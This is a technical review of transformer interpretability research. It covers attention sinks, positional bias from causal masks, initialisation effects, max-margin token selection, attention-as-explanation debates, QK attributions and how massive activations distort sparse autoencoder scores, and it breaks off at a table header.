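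Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks with residual connections and varied the position of the correct answer in the training data. When the answer was equally likely to be at the first or last item, networks with RoPE and a causal mask did better at both ends than in the middle, by 47 and 24 points. Networks with RoPE and no mask also did better at both ends, by 25 and 28 points. When the answer was always in the middle, networks with RoPE and a causal mask did better on the middle item than at either end, by about 54 points.

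Without a positional encoding, the masked networks favoured the first item wherever the answers were in the training data. Even when the answer was always at the last item, they favoured the first by 20 points. The mask therefore creates a preference for the start, but a network that also has a positional encoding can learn almost any other preference from its data.

Either explanation is thus enough to account for the bias in small networks. To apply the data explanation to real language models, researchers would need to know how often predicting the next word in ordinary text depends on the text's beginning, middle or end. Wu and colleagues note that this is still unclear.

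### Does the mask force attention sinks?

Wu and colleagues argue that sinks arise naturally from the graph of the mask, and Chowdhury makes the stronger claim that geometry makes them unavoidable. Wu and colleagues' evidence is that sinks appear on the tokens identified in their theorems, which are the first token of the whole text under a sliding window and all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask. They also observed sinks in their own small networks, but those networks were trained. In their example, attention is almost even in the first layer, while in the second layer each later token gives the first token a weight between 0.60 and 0.99.

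The mask is the same before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why sinks appear only during training, or why Gu and colleagues could move them to another position by changing the data. Wu and colleagues also point out that softmax never cuts a connection completely, whereas a function that can set weights to zero reduces sinks. But Gu and colleagues found almost no sinks with sigmoid attention, which doesn't cut connections either.

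The mask probably contributes indirectly, by keeping the first token's attention output from mixing with other tokens.

### From influence to accuracy

Most of the evidence for the structural account concerns influence rather than whether a model finds the right information. Chowdhury says his measure doesn't directly capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and retrieval accuracy for future work.

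The measures can disagree. A position with little influence on average can have a large influence in a text where it holds the answer, because trained attention depends on content. Conversely, a model may be very sensitive to changes in its first token because it uses that token as an attention sink, even if the token carries no useful information. A high peak at the start of a trained model's profile may therefore partly reflect the sink rather than better use of the opening text.

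Llama recalled 64-item lists almost perfectly, which is direct evidence that a model with a causal mask and a residual stream can retrieve accurately from the middle. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained to favour the middle support the same conclusion. Both experiments used short inputs and training that specifically rewarded the middle, so they don't show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect on long documents. How accuracy varies with position in current models has to be measured separately.

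Herasimchyk and colleagues' scaling of attention outputs could test more directly whether the structural account explains retrieval errors. The scaling shifts influence between the start and end of a text without retraining the model, and the model's top prediction stayed the same for 83% to 94% of the prompts. If the structural account does explain these errors, the scaling should also shift accuracy between early and late passages.

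## What preferences come from initialisation and gradient descent?

The causal mask and the residual stream can produce a U-shaped influence profile across token positions, whatever the random seed. Random initialisation and gradient descent can also favour content, such as particular output tokens, informative words or directions in the vectors that attention compares.

Li and colleagues found that untrained GPT-2-style models prefer certain next tokens, and that this preference grows with model size and text length. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, one seed's favourite token ranked first for 5.2% of 64-token sequences and about twice that share of 1,024-token sequences. The seed alone doesn't always determine the favourite token, since one smaller model had a different favourite at each length.

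### Why an untrained model has a favourite token

If the last position's final vectors for different texts point in similar directions, the same next token often gets the highest score. Li and colleagues averaged the final vectors of 2,000 random sequences and checked which token scored highest for the average direction. Across 100 untrained models, this token matched the model's most frequent prediction 76% of the time.

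They then removed parts of the network. The average cosine similarity between the final vectors of different sequences was 0.46 in the full model, 0.25 with only MLPs and 0.0001 with only attention. The MLPs therefore start the contraction towards one direction, and attention amplifies it.

The MLPs do this because their activation function treats positive and negative numbers differently. For example, max(0, z) produces vectors with only non-negative entries, which therefore point partly the same way. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers before the function is applied, they have an average of 1/√(2π) and an average square of 1/2 afterwards. The outputs for two unrelated inputs then have an expected cosine of (1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π, about 0.32. A second layer raises this to 0.49, and Li and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 with more layers. With tanh, which treats positive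 and negative numbers symmetrically, the expected cosine stays at zero.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of max(0, z) that is almost linear near zero. LayerNorm makes the inputs to GELU large enough for GELU's asymmetry to matter. The inputs had a standard deviation of about 0.55 with LayerNorm and 0.011 without it.

Attention amplifies the contraction because the nearly even averaging in an untrained head keeps mainly what the vectors share. If the vectors start with a cosine of 1/π, the averages of two different T-token sequences have an expected cosine of

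T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 tokens this is 0.98, which matches the simulation. The formula also fits the stronger preference on longer texts.

The small LLaMA-2-style model had a much weaker preference, and what it preferred changed with every length. This is probably because one of the two projections its MLP multiplies together is negative as often as positive at initialisation, so the products have no shared positive average. Llama and Qwen models use this kind of MLP, so they probably lack the strong form of this preference.

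### Traces of the seed after training

Li and colleagues also developed SeedPrint, a test of whether two models come from the same initialisation. It gives both models the same random inputs and selects the dimensions of the final hidden layer that have the highest averages in both. For each of these dimensions, it calculates a rank correlation across inputs, which is high if the inputs that produce large values in one model also produce large values in the other. SeedPrint then compares these correlations with those from two tables of random numbers put through the same steps, and treats a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of common origin.

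They trained 12-layer LLaMA-style models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order:

| Models compared | Range of p-values |
|---|---|
| Two untrained models with different seeds | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| An untrained model and its own trained version | 0.000000001 to 0.003 |
| An untrained model and a trained model with another seed | 0.10 to 0.49 |

The test also identified a model after further training on computer code, where four existing methods failed. It linked Llama 2 7B to models derived from it by training on 5 million to 500 billion more tokens, although the evidence was weaker for CodeLlama, which had the most additional training (p = 0.002). The test could help establish whether a company built its model from someone else's.

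The Llama 2 comparisons start from a trained model, so they show common ancestry but not that traces of the original random weights survive. The direct evidence that such traces survive comes from the small models, and even there the correlations were weak. A rank correlation also stays the same if a model adds the same amount for every input. SeedPrint therefore shows that a trained network still responds to random inputs somewhat as it did before training, but not that it still prefers the same output token.

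### Does initialisation cause attention sinks?

Li and colleagues trace attention sinks to the first token's attention output, which isn't mixed with information from other tokens. They found that in an untrained layer, where attention is nearly even, the variance of the output at position i is about 1/i of the first token's.

To test whether this difference leads to a sink, they trained 12-layer LLaMA-2-style models that multiplied the attention output at position i by either √i or √(i/2048), where 2,048 is the maximum text length. Both corrections make the initial variance the same at every position. They used a threshold of 0.25 for the sink rate.

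| Scaling of attention output | Sink rate | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 21.33 | 30.36 |
| √i | Reduced | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| √(i/2048) | Near zero | 21.02 | 30.48 |

The experiment supports a role for the first token's unmixed output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of initialisation, because the scaling stayed in place throughout training. Unequal variance can't be the whole explanation, because the two corrections equalise it equally well and differ only by a constant factor of about 45, yet only one nearly eliminated the sink. That version multiplies the first token's attention output by 0.02, which may leave too weak a signal for the early MLPs to amplify.

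Li and colleagues call the attention sink a by-product of the initial variance rather than a learned strategy. That claim is too strong, because Gu and colleagues moved the sink to other positions by changing only the training data. Applying the correction at the start of training and then phasing it out would be a better test of whether the initial state matters.

### How gradient descent selects a token

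*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses the implicit bias of gradient descent in a simple attention model that classifies texts as positive or negative. The model's only query is a trainable vector p, like the query of BERT's [CLS] token. Token t gets the score p·k_t, where k_t is its key. The model predicts the label from the dot product of a fixed vector with the attention-weighted sum of the tokens' values. Each token therefore counts for or against the correct label by a fixed amount per unit of attention, and the best token is the one that counts most in its favour.

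The loss falls as attention moves to the best token. Softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly one, so once p ranks the best token first everywhere, making p longer always lowers the loss further. The length of p therefore grows without limit.

Many directions of p rank the best token first. Under the conditions of the theorems, gradient descent tends towards the direction of the shortest p for which

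p·(k_best − k_other) ≥ 1

for every other token in every training text. Support vector machines, a classic method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible margin, solve the same kind of problem.

Suppose a text has two tokens, the best one with key (2, 0) and the other with key (0, 1). The difference between the keys is (2, −1), so the condition is 2p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is p = (0.4, −0.2), which points along (2, −1). The two scores are then 0.8 and −0.2, and the best token gets 73% of the attention. The vector (0.5, 0) also separates the scores by 1 but is longer. If both vectors are stretched to a length of 2.24, (0.4, −0.2) leaves 0.7% of the attention on the other token, while (0.5, 0) leaves 1.1%.

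Only the tokens that score closest to the best token determine the direction. A third token with key (−3, 0) would already score 2 below the best token, so p would stay the same. A third token with key (1, −1) would score only 0.2 below it, so p would change to (0.67, 0.33).

Attention then narrows to one token as p grows. In the two-token example, making p ten times longer widens the score gap from 1 to 10 and raises the best token's weight from 73% to 99.995%. This narrowing comes from the exponential in softmax. The loss doesn't directly reward it, and the theorems hold for many different loss functions.

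### What the theorems assume

The data must be separable, meaning a single p can rank the selected token first in every training text. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the best direction from any starting point only when there is one training text and all its unselected tokens are equally unhelpful. For several texts with arbitrary tokens, p must start long enough and close enough to the final direction.

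In that general case, the selected token only has to be better than its closest competitors, those with a score gap of exactly 1 in the shortest solution. Attention can therefore settle on a token that isn't the best in the text, and the starting weights can determine which token it settles on. The paper also studies training p together with the vector that reads the label, but leaves open whether gradient descent converges in that case.

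As a practical check, a vision transformer was trained on small images for 400 epochs. The attention of its [CLS] token narrowed to fewer patches as the last layer's query-key weights grew. This agrees with the theory, but larger attention scores make softmax sharper whatever direction the weights point in. The experiment didn't test whether the weights approached the maximum-margin direction.

### When the embeddings also learn

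Tarzanagh and colleagues take each token's usefulness as given. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, showed how the model can learn it from word counts. In their model, the initial embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each token) are random. For a token s, they subtract its number of occurrences in negative texts from its number in positive texts and divide by the total number of tokens in the data. If α_s is the result, one step of gradient descent changes the token's embedding to approximately

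E_s + (η/2) α_s v

where η is the step size and v is the fixed vector that reads the label. Suppose "great" occurs 30 times in positive reviews and 5 times in negative ones, in a collection of 5,000 tokens. Its α is 0.005, so its embedding moves slightly towards v. A word that is equally common in both kinds of review has an α of zero and gets no such push.

They then freeze the embeddings and train only p. Their theorem assumes that each text contains exactly one token that occurs only with its label, while all other tokens are equally common with both labels. The length of p again grows without limit. If its direction converges, p gives the highest score in each text to the token that reveals the label, and separates the tokens it selects from the rest by the maximum margin. Unlike the earlier general result, this one doesn't require p to start near the solution. However, p may also select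 some irrelevant tokens unless a further condition holds.

The theorem applies only to models far wider than practical ones. It requires a first step of at least 4n²T² for n texts of T tokens, and an embedding width that grows with the sixteenth power of that step. Even two texts of two tokens each would need a width of more than 10⁴⁴. The experiments are better evidence that the pattern can occur in usable models. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of one-layer and two-layer models on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Words that occurred mainly with one label got higher attention scores.

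The training data excluded punctuation and very common words, which are among the tokens that often become attention sinks in language models. The experiments therefore can't show whether attention would have gone to those tokens instead.

Token selection favours the most useful token in a text, which is compatible with attention sinks because a sink can be the most useful choice. Suppose the ordinary tokens would change the output by −0.2 and −0.5 in the direction of the correct answer, and BOS would change it by 0. BOS is then the best token, so the theory would predict nearly all the attention on BOS, as the no-op account does.

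The sharpening effect applies to any softmax head whose score gaps grow. The maximum-margin direction is less certain to carry over to large language models, where each token has its own query and the value vectors change during training. These models also use optimisers that differ from plain gradient descent. Weight decay and a limited number of training steps keep their weights finite.

### Symmetric and directional attention weights

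The training objective also affects which tokens' features matter for attention. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) combines the query and key matrices into one matrix, W = W_q W_kᵀ. Without positional encoding or the division by √d_k, the score between tokens i and j is x_iᵀ W x_j. The rows of W correspond to features of the attending token i, and the columns to features of the attended token j.

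When token j helps to predict token i, training adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to W. If x_i is (1, 0) and x_j is (0, 1), this changes the entry in row 1, column 2. In two-way training, where the model fills in hidden words as BERT does, token i also helps to predict token j, which changes the entry in row 2, column 1. If the two changes are similar in size, W becomes more symmetric. In next-token training, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one, so the matching change does not occur.

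Saponati and colleagues argue that next-token training also gives W more unusually large columns than rows. This effect depends on the word order of real text. They find no difference between the two kinds of training when every token is equally likely at every position, because each token then serves as context as often as it is a target. Their derivation leaves softmax out of the gradient and treats embeddings as independent random vectors.

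They measure symmetry by splitting W into a symmetric part, S = (W + Wᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, N = (W − Wᵀ)/2. The score is based on

(‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖W‖²

which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. Their printed formula multiplies this by 2, which conflicts with their stated range of −1 to 1, so comparisons between models are safer than the absolute values. The directionality score is

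(r − c) / (r + c)

where r is the total length of the unusually long rows and c is that of the unusually long columns. Negative scores mean that large columns dominate.

They applied both measures to dozens of language models, including the BERT, GPT, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and to vision and audio models. These are some of the medians across layers:

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
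|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Two-way | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | Two-way | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| BERT-tiny | Two-way | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ModernBERT-base | Two-way | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Next-token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | Next-token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | Next-token | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Next-token | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The difference in symmetry is fairly consistent, although ModernBERT scores only slightly higher than Llama 2 13B. The difference in directionality is less reliable. BERT-tiny has one of the most directional matrices despite its two-way training, and the full results list Llama 3 8B twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01. In encoder-decoder models, the encoder and decoder didn't differ significantly in directionality.

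These measurements include large models, but the matrix isn't exactly what those models use. Saponati and colleagues sum the matrices of all heads in a layer, but each head applies softmax separately, so opposite patterns in different heads can cancel out in the sum. Llama and Mistral also use RoPE, so the combined matrix gives the actual scores only for a token's attention to itself, where the relative rotation is zero.

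A more controlled comparison used the same 12-layer BERT design for two-way and next-token training. The symmetry and directionality scores both started at zero. On Wikipedia text, two-way training then produced more symmetry, while next-token training produced more directionality. The difference in directionality was smaller on two other datasets.

Saponati and colleagues also initialised two-way models symmetrically by setting W_k equal to W_q. With 12 layers, these models had a lower final loss than ordinary models on Wikipedia (0.247 against 0.256) and on a large web dataset (0.274 against 0.297). They matched the ordinary models' final loss in 20% and 35% fewer epochs, respectively. On a smaller set of online comments, they trained no faster and had a slightly higher loss (1.430 against 1.419).

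## Do attention weights explain an output?

Attention weights alone can't show which words are behind an output, though people often read attention maps that way. An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every other token, which sets the proportions in which a head mixes value vectors. It doesn't show how long those vectors are, what they contain or why they received those weights.

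Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on BOS, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on "key", whose value vector has length 5. BOS then contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and "key" contributes one of length 0.5. An attention map would make BOS look nine times as important as "key", even though the vector "key" contributes is more than five times as long. Many attention sinks have very short value vectors, so it is easy to overestimate their contribution by looking only at the weights.

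### Multiplying weights by values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a norm-based measure that corrects for this. It takes the length of what token j actually adds to token i:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here α_ij is the attention weight, W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the output matrix, which can also stretch or shrink that vector.

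They applied it to BERT-base on Wikipedia text. [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops had large weights but mostly small contributions. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The [SEP] vector therefore tended to be shortest where it received the most attention, which supports Clark and colleagues' idea that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones but nearly the same attention weights, so an attention map can't show that BERT discounts them.

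The measure ignores direction, so two contributions of length 3 that point in opposite directions both look important even though they cancel out. It also gives a high score to a sink that adds the same long vector to every token, whether or not later layers use that vector.

A simpler correction is to delete the sinks from the attention map. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, did this for the translation model NLLB-200. With four African target languages, 83% to 91% of the decoder's attention to the source sentence went to tokens without content, mostly the end-of-sequence token. They set these weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This raised the average attention's cosine similarity to a perfectly even distribution from 36.7% to 70.7%.

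Part of that rise is automatic, because deleting the largest weight makes most distributions more even. Rescaling also hides which heads are dormant. After rescaling, a head that puts 0.99 on the end-of-sequence token and 0.01 on a noun looks the same as a head that puts all its weight on the noun. Mutisya and Mugane also compare languages by the entropy of the filtered weights, and report figures of 6.5 to 6.9 bits. These figures can't describe attention over their source sentences, which average 22 tokens, because the maximum entropy for 22 tokens is about 4.5 bits.

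### The dispute of 2019

The best-known argument about attention as explanation comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which predates the term "attention sink". The paper mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, rather than transformers. In these models, a single attention layer averages the network's vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the average.

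One test of whether attention weights explain a prediction is whether they agree with other measures of importance. In a BiLSTM trained on IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, and the correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. A BiLSTM's vector at each position already contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to a position isn't the same as attention to the word there. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer.

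If attention weights explain an output, different weights should also lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. Shuffling often had little effect on the output, and the search found very different weights for many texts. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste". With alternative weights that favoured "was", the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. However, when the task was to recognise diabetes from medical records, where a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis, moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

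In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but disputed the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes them. Many weightings will give the same answer because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model only has to produce one number, so the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

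Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned weights with equal weights. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. If a task barely needs attention, changing the attention can't reveal much about whether it explains the predictions. They also trained eight models from different random seeds and found that on some texts, the weights varied widely even though the models weren't trained to make them differ.

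Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. These adversarial models succeeded. On IMDb, one had an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different attention. Finally, they used each model's weights to combine the outputs of a simple network that processes every word separately, and trained that network on the task. These are its F1 scores:

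| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on those words. The adversarial IMDb model in the table differed more from the original than the one with an F1 score of 0.906, so an adversarial model closer to the original might have done better.

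The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that their adversarial models should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

### Many patterns for one task

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on a task with a known solution. The models read nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]", and predicted the next bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to identify the most recent unclosed bracket. The obvious method is to attend to that bracket.

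Wen and colleagues prove that perfectly even attention can also solve the task. A model can give an opening bracket and its partner opposite value vectors, so that every closed pair cancels out in the average. After "[()", only the vector for "[" remains. If several brackets are still open, the MLP can use their nesting depth to find the latest one. Models restricted to perfectly even attention achieved more than 99% accuracy.

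They also derive a general condition for two-layer models whose first layer encodes only the type and depth of each bracket. To predict optimally at every length, such a model must satisfy

(k_open − k_close) · (q − q′) = 0

for every matching pair of brackets and any two queries q and q′ from closing brackets. The difference in score between the two partners must therefore be the same for all these queries. Many attention patterns satisfy this, and most don't resemble the obvious method.

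Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random initialisations, all with at least 97% accuracy, and compared their second-layer attention on one string of 16 brackets. The average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they restricted the first layer to bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained architecture can make the patterns more consistent.

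A model can thus work well with a nearly random attention pattern, but randomising a trained model's attention can still harm it, because its value vectors developed together with its original pattern.

### Combining layers and intervening

Attention rollout also ignores the value vectors, and the error grows with depth because rollout multiplies the attention maps across layers. Suppose every token after BOS puts 0.9 of its attention on BOS in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema weight the residual stream and attention equally, so each layer multiplies the other tokens' share by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After 12 layers their share is 0.55¹², or about 0.0008, so rollout assigns 99.9% of the credit to BOS even if its value vectors are zero.

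Even without sinks, the causal mask would make rollout favour early tokens. A rollout map of one text therefore mixes what is specific to that text with a position bias that appears on any text. Averaged over many texts, rollout can describe that bias well, as Herasimchyk and colleagues showed with their improved version, but it is much less suitable for explaining a single answer.

*AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout, applied to a generative model that processes images and text, produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout's average precision in locating the relevant parts of images was 43.6, compared with 65.5 for AtMan's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. Some of the gap may be due to the changes the researchers had to make to use rollout on a generative model. *Layer-wise Positional Bias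 in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues more generally that rollout reveals internal routing but doesn't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

Measuring influence requires changing something in the model and observing the result, and for sinks the type of change matters. Setting a sink's value vector to zero removes its content without changing any attention weights in that layer. Blocking attention to the sink increases all the other weights, and so does dropping the first token from the cache.

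Fesser and colleagues found no-op sinks in vision transformers. Zeroing a sink's value made little difference, but blocking attention to it was disruptive. A researcher who only blocked attention might conclude that the sink holds important information, when its function is to keep the other weights small.

### Why a head attends where it does

An intervention can show that attention to a token matters without explaining why the head attended to it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this missing explanation the core remaining problem in understanding attention. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question, an attention map may show that it attended to option B but not how it selected B.

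Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic to answer such questions, called QK attributions. It uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. People can often give a feature a label, such as "first name", by looking at the texts that activate it. The SAE writes the residual stream at the query position q and the key position k as

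x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + e_k

where f_i and f_j are features, a_i and c_j are their activations, b is a constant bias and the e terms are whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If W combines the head's query and key matrices, the score x_qᵀ W x_k expands into

Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W f_j) + Σ_j c_j (bᵀ W f_j) + Σ_i a_i (f_iᵀ W b) + bᵀ W b + error terms

The first sum contains every pairing of a query feature with a key feature. The second pairs the constant query bias with the key features, so it raises or lowers a token's attention score regardless of what the query token contains. GPT-2's learned query bias makes the model attend more to the first token in the same way.

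Without RoPE, the next two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them out. With RoPE, they can depend on distance. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the bias-with-bias term to estimate where heads in Gemma 2 attend by default. By this estimate, one head mostly favours the previous token.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate which heads are worth explaining. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h's contribution is

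a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where v_s and v_t are the directions of the two features, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and p_s and p_t are the two positions. Like the norm-based measure, this product takes the value vector into account as well as the attention weight.

### Standing preferences for names and answers

The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. One prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model had to continue a later "Aunt Mary". Some heads matched "Mary" in the query with features for "token after 'Mary'" in the key. Features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. The query bias interacted with general name features too, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in any context.

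They tested a similar mechanism on a prompt about "Aunt Sally". When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get this result. Other heads can therefore compensate for an edited one, so single-head interventions understate a head's effect.

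In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads had a standing preference for tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Query features for multiple-choice questions strengthened this preference. Suppose the standing preference adds 2 to the correct option's score and the other two options score 0. The correct option then gets 79% of the attention among the three, or 99% if the multiple-choice context adds another 3 to its score.

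Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and the model's answer changed in ways that supported this mechanism. But editing a key feature changes both its product with the query bias and its products with the query features. The test therefore shows that the heads use the feature, but it doesn't show how much of their attention comes from the standing preference.

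Further work also suggests that "correct answer" was too narrow a label. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining heads on a wide range of texts and re-examined one head that selects answers. None of the examples that activated this head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also attended to content that the model had marked as relevant in sentiment classification and dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples in detail.

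HeadVis selects some of the token pairs for analysis by the length of the head's output, which is essentially Kobayashi and colleagues' measure. This should keep no-op sinks from dominating the selection. One of Luger and colleagues' examples shows why a word with little meaning isn't necessarily a sink. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to the position of "a", and the later head tends to link places that don't belong together. An attention map shows the heavy weight on "a" but not the copied features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27.

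### Limits of QK attributions

QK attributions explain one score at a time, but softmax makes positions compete for attention. A token with a score of 5 gets nearly all the attention if the only other token scores 0, and half of it if the other token also scores 5. An attribution for the first token would be the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, but have to look for important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score, and that their analysis of individual token pairs wouldn't detect it. A no-op sink depends on this kind of competition, with the sink as B.

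Positional information causes a second difficulty. With RoPE, the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, which no SAE feature represents. If a text mentions several aunts, the head should probably attend most to the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues left this case for later work.

The SAE's reconstruction error also leaves gaps in the explanation. In the multiple-choice example, the researchers couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" feature arose from the question and the option "1945" because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

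Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAEs. They collect queries together with keys that match them in one chosen respect and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same, and calculate

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where E is the average over many examples. The main directions of ΔC show which parts of the query and key vectors encode the match. In small attention heads trained on an artificial task, swapping those parts between two keys moved the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts had much less effect. Lee and colleagues then used the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B to find the directions that encode categories of words, and to measure how much of a score those directions leave unexplained.

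The researcher must choose in advance which kind of match to look for. The subtraction also removes any preference that affects matching and non-matching keys equally. The method can therefore identify what a head compares, but it would miss the kind of standing preference that the bias terms in QK attributions reveal.

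## How do massive activations distort measurements of a model's internals?

Researchers judge many tools for studying a model's internal vectors by how much of the variation in those vectors each tool explains. A single massive activation can produce most of that variation, so a tool can score well by capturing that activation and little else. The best evidence for this concerns sparse autoencoders, which QK attributions rely on.

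### How an SAE is trained and scored

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which adds up the active features' directions. For a residual stream vector x, a common version computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − μ − b_dec) + b_enc))

x̂ = μ + b_dec + Dz

Here μ is the average training vector, and each column of D is a feature's direction, with length 1. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. Without a limit on active features, an SAE could copy every vector without finding meaningful parts. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to limit active features. The first adds a penalty to the loss based on the sum of the activations, and the second, JumpReLU, sets activations below a learned threshold to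 zero.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They usually trained five SAEs per model from different random seeds, on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four features per dimension of the residual stream (3,072 features for GPT-2's 768 dimensions), with at most 64 active at once.

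Researchers usually score an SAE by its fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

An FVU of 0.004 means that the SAE explains 99.6% of the variance. A feature's importance is the amount by which the language model's loss rises when that feature's activation is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and the model runs on the result.

### One direction with most of the variance

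The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and all other tokens have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 300, the first principal component accounts for 97% of the total variance, even though 99 of 100 tokens have a value of 0 along it.

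In Delisle and Tan's ten models, w ranged from about 70% to 99.9%. Training creates this dominance. In the trained Pythia-160M, w rose from 5% at the embeddings to 93% after the fourth layer, but in three untrained copies it stayed near or below 5% in every layer.

The models' predictions depend on this direction. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along it with the overall average, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss at 2.60, so in this model the value depends on position and hardly on the text. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the position-based replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

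### What the variance score hides

The total FVU is a weighted average of the FVU along the dominant direction and the FVU in all the others, which Delisle and Tan call content:

FVU_total = w · FVU_dominant + (1 − w) · FVU_content

An SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly makes the first term close to zero. Dividing by 1 − w then gives

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w)

For GPT-2, the reported unexplained share is 0.4% and w is 0.97, so the corrected share is 0.004 / (1 − 0.97), or about 13%. The measured value is 14.1%, and the difference comes from rounding. When w is close to 1, a small error in w changes the result a lot, so the correction needs precise inputs.

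| Model | Dominant direction's share (w) | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
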